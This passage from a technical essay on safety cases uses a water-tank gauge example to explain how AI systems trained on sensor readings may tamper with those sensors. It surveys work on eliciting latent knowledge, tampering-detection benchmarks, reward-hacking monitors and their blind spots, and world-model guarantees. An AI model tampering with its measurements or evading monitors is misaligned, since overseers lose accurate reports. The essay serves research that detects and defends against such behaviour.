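| At most one gauge is wrong at a time | Failure records, gauges of three kinds, separate power supplies | A shared cause that nobody has listed | two gauges fail together, or someone replaces a gauge with a different type |
| Healthy gauges can show level 5 | A dipstick check at level 5 | Somebody changes the scale later | a technician recalibrates a gauge |
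| The dipstick is accurate | A calibration certificate | Wear, or a misreading | the dipstick disagrees with all three gauges |
| The controller affects the readings only by changing the level | A review of wiring and software access | An access path that the review missed | the software or wiring changes |

Every number should also have its source. An entry of "0.00005 per month" should include the failure rate of 0.001 and the estimated shared part of 5 per cent from which it was calculated, and the name of whoever made the estimate. If the argument relies on a model's count of tolerable faults, it should also include Al-Eryani's threshold for the weakest response that counts. Otherwise a later reader cannot tell whether a small change in the model would alter the result.

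The case also has to cover what people do after a verdict. DW reported that the Lion Air investigators found the 737 MAX's designers had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond to malfunctions, although those assumptions followed industry guidelines. For the tank, the entry could require an operator to close the inflow within two minutes of a disagreement between gauges, and give the results of unannounced drills.

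Some premises will have no evidence beyond an expert's opinion. They should stay in the table, marked as assumptions, with the name of the person who accepted them and a date for review. If the tank's owner later buys a fourth gauge or pays for more dipstick checks, the table shows which of these assumptions the new measurements would test.

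## When the monitored system can affect its own sensors

The safety case for the tank assumes that the controller affects the readings only by changing the water level. For a simple controller, a review of the wiring can support this assumption. It is harder to defend when the controller is an AI system trained to produce good readings, because the training rewards altering the gauge as much as keeping the water low.

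A system can interfere with its sensors without any intention to deceive. Suppose a planning program compares 10,000 plans and chooses the one most likely to keep a water gauge's reading below 5. A hundred of the plans control the water well, and each keeps the reading below 5 99 per cent of the time. One other plan has the side effect of making the gauge show a low level whatever the water does, so it meets the target every time. The program chooses that plan, even though it is the only one of the 10,000 that disturbs the gauge.

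### Failures that coincide with violations

The harm from a gauge's errors depends on when they happen. Suppose a tank overflows on 100 days out of 10,000, and its gauge is wrong on 100 days. A wrong reading hides the overflow if there is one that day and causes a false alarm otherwise, so the 100 errors could hide every overflow or none.

| When the gauge is wrong | Overflows reported | Overflows hidden | False alarms | Chance of an overflow on a day without an alarm |
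|---|---|---|---|---|
| On random days | 99 | 1 | 99 | 0.01% |
| On 50 overflow days and 50 others | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Only on overflow days | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1% |

The gauge is right on 99 per cent of days in every row. But in the last row, a day without an alarm has a 1 per cent chance of overflow, the same as if nobody had looked at the gauge. The operator may even trust this gauge more, because it never raises a false alarm.

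Random dipstick checks find the same error rate in all three rows. The operator can tell the rows apart only by checking the gauge during overflows. With one overflow every 100 days, the 300 or so checks needed to support a 1 per cent limit would take about 82 years. Staged overflows are quicker, but they are useful only if the controller acts as it would in a real one.

Extra gauges also help less when the controller can alter them. Voting works only if few enough gauges are faulty, and a controller that can alter one gauge may be able to alter them all.

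### Predicting the readings and reporting the state

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A trained model takes a camera's video so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program tries many series of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best. Some series are too complicated for people to follow. If one of these ends with the diamond gone but the camera still showing it, people will rate it as a success.

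To predict such a video correctly, the predictor must internally represent what happened to the camera. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such information. The earlier proof that a monitor cannot confirm its own readings does not rule out a solution, because it covers anything computed from the readings alone, and the predictor also receives the actions.

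An obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's information about the vault into an answer. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

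| Case | Is the diamond there? | What a person would answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Training: an obvious theft | no | no | no | no |
| Training: obvious interference with the camera | no | no | no | no |
| Later: interference that people cannot detect | no | yes | no | yes |

Both reporters match every label in training, so the data give no reason to prefer either. If people mislabel even a few training cases, the human simulator copies the mistakes and scores better.

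Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them. A sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all, and they consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

Another approach is to look for better labels. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result using their knowledge of the plan. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get some of these cases wrong. A reporter that draws the best conclusions available with human concepts would get them right, but would still miss interference that depends on facts no human knows. AI assistants could teach people some of those facts, but training a predictor may uncover them faster than people can learn them.

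Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that these methods aren't guaranteed to work, but not how often they would fail in practice.

A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations with identical video, one with the diamond safe and one with a hacked camera. The human simulator gives the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. This is not enough by itself, because a reporter's answers could depend on an irrelevant difference between the two situations.

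Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument into two theorems. They consider AI systems that perform optimally however conditions change, and ask what feedback can teach them:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every such system ends up predicting the evaluator's judgement instead of reporting its own best guess.
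- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, the same result is possible, though not certain.

The second theorem assumes that the training method does not favour one system over another when both perform equally well in training. It does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal calculations or favour honest systems in some other way.

An example from Friedl and colleagues shows why the source of the labels matters. An AI system answers questions about the weather using one station's reports, and that station's wind gauge jams at "no wind". If training rewards answers that match the report, "no wind" earns the most reward. If training instead compares the answers with another station's observations, a capable system has to estimate the wind from the first station's other measurements.

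There is some evidence that models contain information their answers leave out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites experiments in which a model's internal state predicted whether a statement was true even when the model's text was misleading. The paper proposes training a model under several labelled levels of oversight, from poor to good, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. But the ideal level never occurs in training, so the training data do not determine how the model will answer there.

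### Experiments on detecting tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets that make part of the problem testable. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detector does not receive in training. In the trusted part of each dataset, the measurements always match the true answer. The untrusted part includes "fake positives", in which every measurement is positive but the true answer is no. The detector has to distinguish these from real positives.

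| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Training examples | Share of fake positives | How well a model predicts single measurements (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Does a short program leave a "diamond" in a list? | 3 properties of the list | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 8% | 0.97 |
| Generated stories | Does an AI in a story reach its profit target? | 3 checks by an auditor | 3,825 | 13% | 0.92 |
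| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | 3 questions about an edited version | 5,313 | 2% | 0.84 |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | 5 to 10 test cases | 113,560 | 4.5% | 0.77 |

The score in the last column, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Roger and colleagues also used AUROC to score how well their detectors ranked real positives above fake ones.

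They first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text, much as the vault's predictor predicts the video. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input. Their most successful probe learns to distinguish trusted examples from examples of failed tampering, where the measurements disagree because only some of them were changed. They hoped it would also detect examples where the tampering succeeded completely.

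This probe scored 0.95 on the vault programs and 0.86 on the stories, as cited in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025). It was also the best method on text properties, but scored well below a probe trained on the true answers. On function correctness, simple baselines beat all the new methods. The language model was worst at predicting measurements on that dataset, so there may have been little for a probe to find.

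Roger and colleagues inserted the mismatches themselves instead of training an AI system to tamper, so the scores do not show how well the methods would detect tampering learned through training. Two of the datasets, text properties and function correctness, also lack the strong traces of failed attempts that the best probe is meant to use.

A companion post, also called *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, suggests that tampering may be easier to detect than other hidden facts, because a failed attempt can leave inconsistent measurements. The post notes that a single yes-or-no measurement cannot show such an inconsistency, and that some kinds of tampering may leave no trace even when they fail. The method also cannot distinguish successful tampering from the AI protecting the measurements against somebody else.

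### Detection in 2025 and 2026

When Daniels and colleagues reran the probe for failed tampering, it scored 0.985 on the vault programs and 0.961 on the stories. They suspect that random differences in training affected these scores, and they warn against comparing them directly with the 2023 scores.

Their own method, ACE, trains two classifiers that agree on the trusted examples but confidently disagree on some of the untrusted ones. One classifier can then learn the true answer while the other learns the combined measurements. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the vault programs and also beat the baselines on the stories. It does not use the untrusted measurements, so it might still work on a system that never leaves failed attempts behind.

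A monitor can also look for unusual internal activity without specifying a cause. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. Detectors trained on easy, correct cases had to flag use of the faulty rule on harder questions. No detector worked across all models and tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, average scores outside arithmetic were below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

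Much of the work in 2026 concerns reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Measurement tampering is one form of it. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) had a language model, GPT-5.4, rate records of AI agents' work for signs of hacking. Removing the agents' written reasoning from the records, which left only actions and results, lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.97 to 0.92. With the threshold set to flag 5 per cent of legitimate runs, however, the share of hacks detected fell from 82 to 44 per cent.

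If 100 out of 10,000 runs involve hacking, such a monitor flags 495 legitimate runs whether or not it has access to the agents' reasoning. It detects 82 hacks with the reasoning and 44 without it, so at best about one alarm in seven is correct. The figures also hold only if the agents do not adapt their reasoning to the monitor.

A low score can also come from an honest failure, and *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports that a more capable monitor is better at telling honest failure from hacking. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) independently regrades the work and compares the agent's claim of success with the new grade rather than the recorded score, because the original grader may have wrongly failed successful work. *RH-Detect* (2026) provides a common benchmark for reward-hacking detectors.

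Other researchers are looking inside the models. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses one probe for a model's assessment of whether a solution is correct and another for its prediction of the solution's score, which is the same distinction as between state and readings. Some test solutions get a high score but only partly solve the task, so the two probes should give different results on them. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains its detector on a model trained with no examples of reward hacking and a model trained only on such examples, then tests it on models whose training data contained between 5 and 90 per cent reward-hacking examples.

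### Sensor trust in safety guarantees

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose proving in advance that an AI system is safe. Their approach uses a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the system against both. They want relevant parts of the world model to be "auditable or monitorable at run time". In their example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold and trigger a backup action if they do not.

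These monitors depend on sensors, so the observation map is one of their assumptions. Suppose a world model of the tank gives the gauge reading as obs(x), where x is the level, and a verifier uses the model to prove that the controller never lets the tank overflow. If the controller can alter the gauge, the proof is still valid for the model, but the model no longer describes the tank. An altered gauge, like the stuck one, may go undetected.

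The engineer can extend the model with a variable g, which is 1 as long as the gauge is intact and 0 once something has altered it. The reading is obs(x) if g = 1 and could be anything if g = 0. The specification becomes G (¬(level = 5) ∧ g = 1), and the verifier has to show that no action the controller takes can set g to 0. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every effect relevant to safety, but somebody still has to find out which actions could affect the gauge, including indirectly.

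Their replies to such worries include building sensors from simple components, with physics-based proofs that any failure or tampering will be revealed. Like the test with covered pixels, this approach could expose problems with the device but not with what is in front of it. They also suggest modelling sensors at the strictest level of their scale, where a guarantee holds in every possible world, and using weaker models for human behaviour.

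Putting the sensors out of the system's reach requires less theory. The tank's controller could have a single output that opens or closes the inflow, while the gauges have their own wiring, power supply and software. The controller could then affect the readings only by changing the flow of water into the tank. This separation is much harder to achieve for an AI agent that writes and runs software on the same computers that record its results, because the agent needs some of that access to do its work.

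A specification can also limit the system's incentives. Dalrymple and colleagues mention proposals that an AI system should have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. A tank controller has to influence the water, so it would need a narrower specification that excludes any incentive to affect the gauge except by changing the water level.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that a guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, that is about 90 per cent. But the bound ε has to hold for the actions the system chooses. As with the 10,000 plans, a search for good readings can favour the actions for which the model is wrong, so an estimate of ε from ordinary operation may be far too low.

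They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That may be true, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI system, and getting reliable answers out of it is the ELK problem again. They also reply more generally that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. In the tank example, a reviewer can find the line "the controller cannot alter the gauge" and ask for the evidence.

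Later proposals have the AI system learn the world model as it operates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that a verifier can also analyse, with guarantees during operation and detection of departures from the specification. If such a model learns from readings that the system has altered, it can learn to predict the altered readings accurately. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety and that errors in observations can persist when a model is updated. Developers who want the model to track the water level therefore need to test it against a gauge the system cannot affect, including when the tank is close to overflowing.
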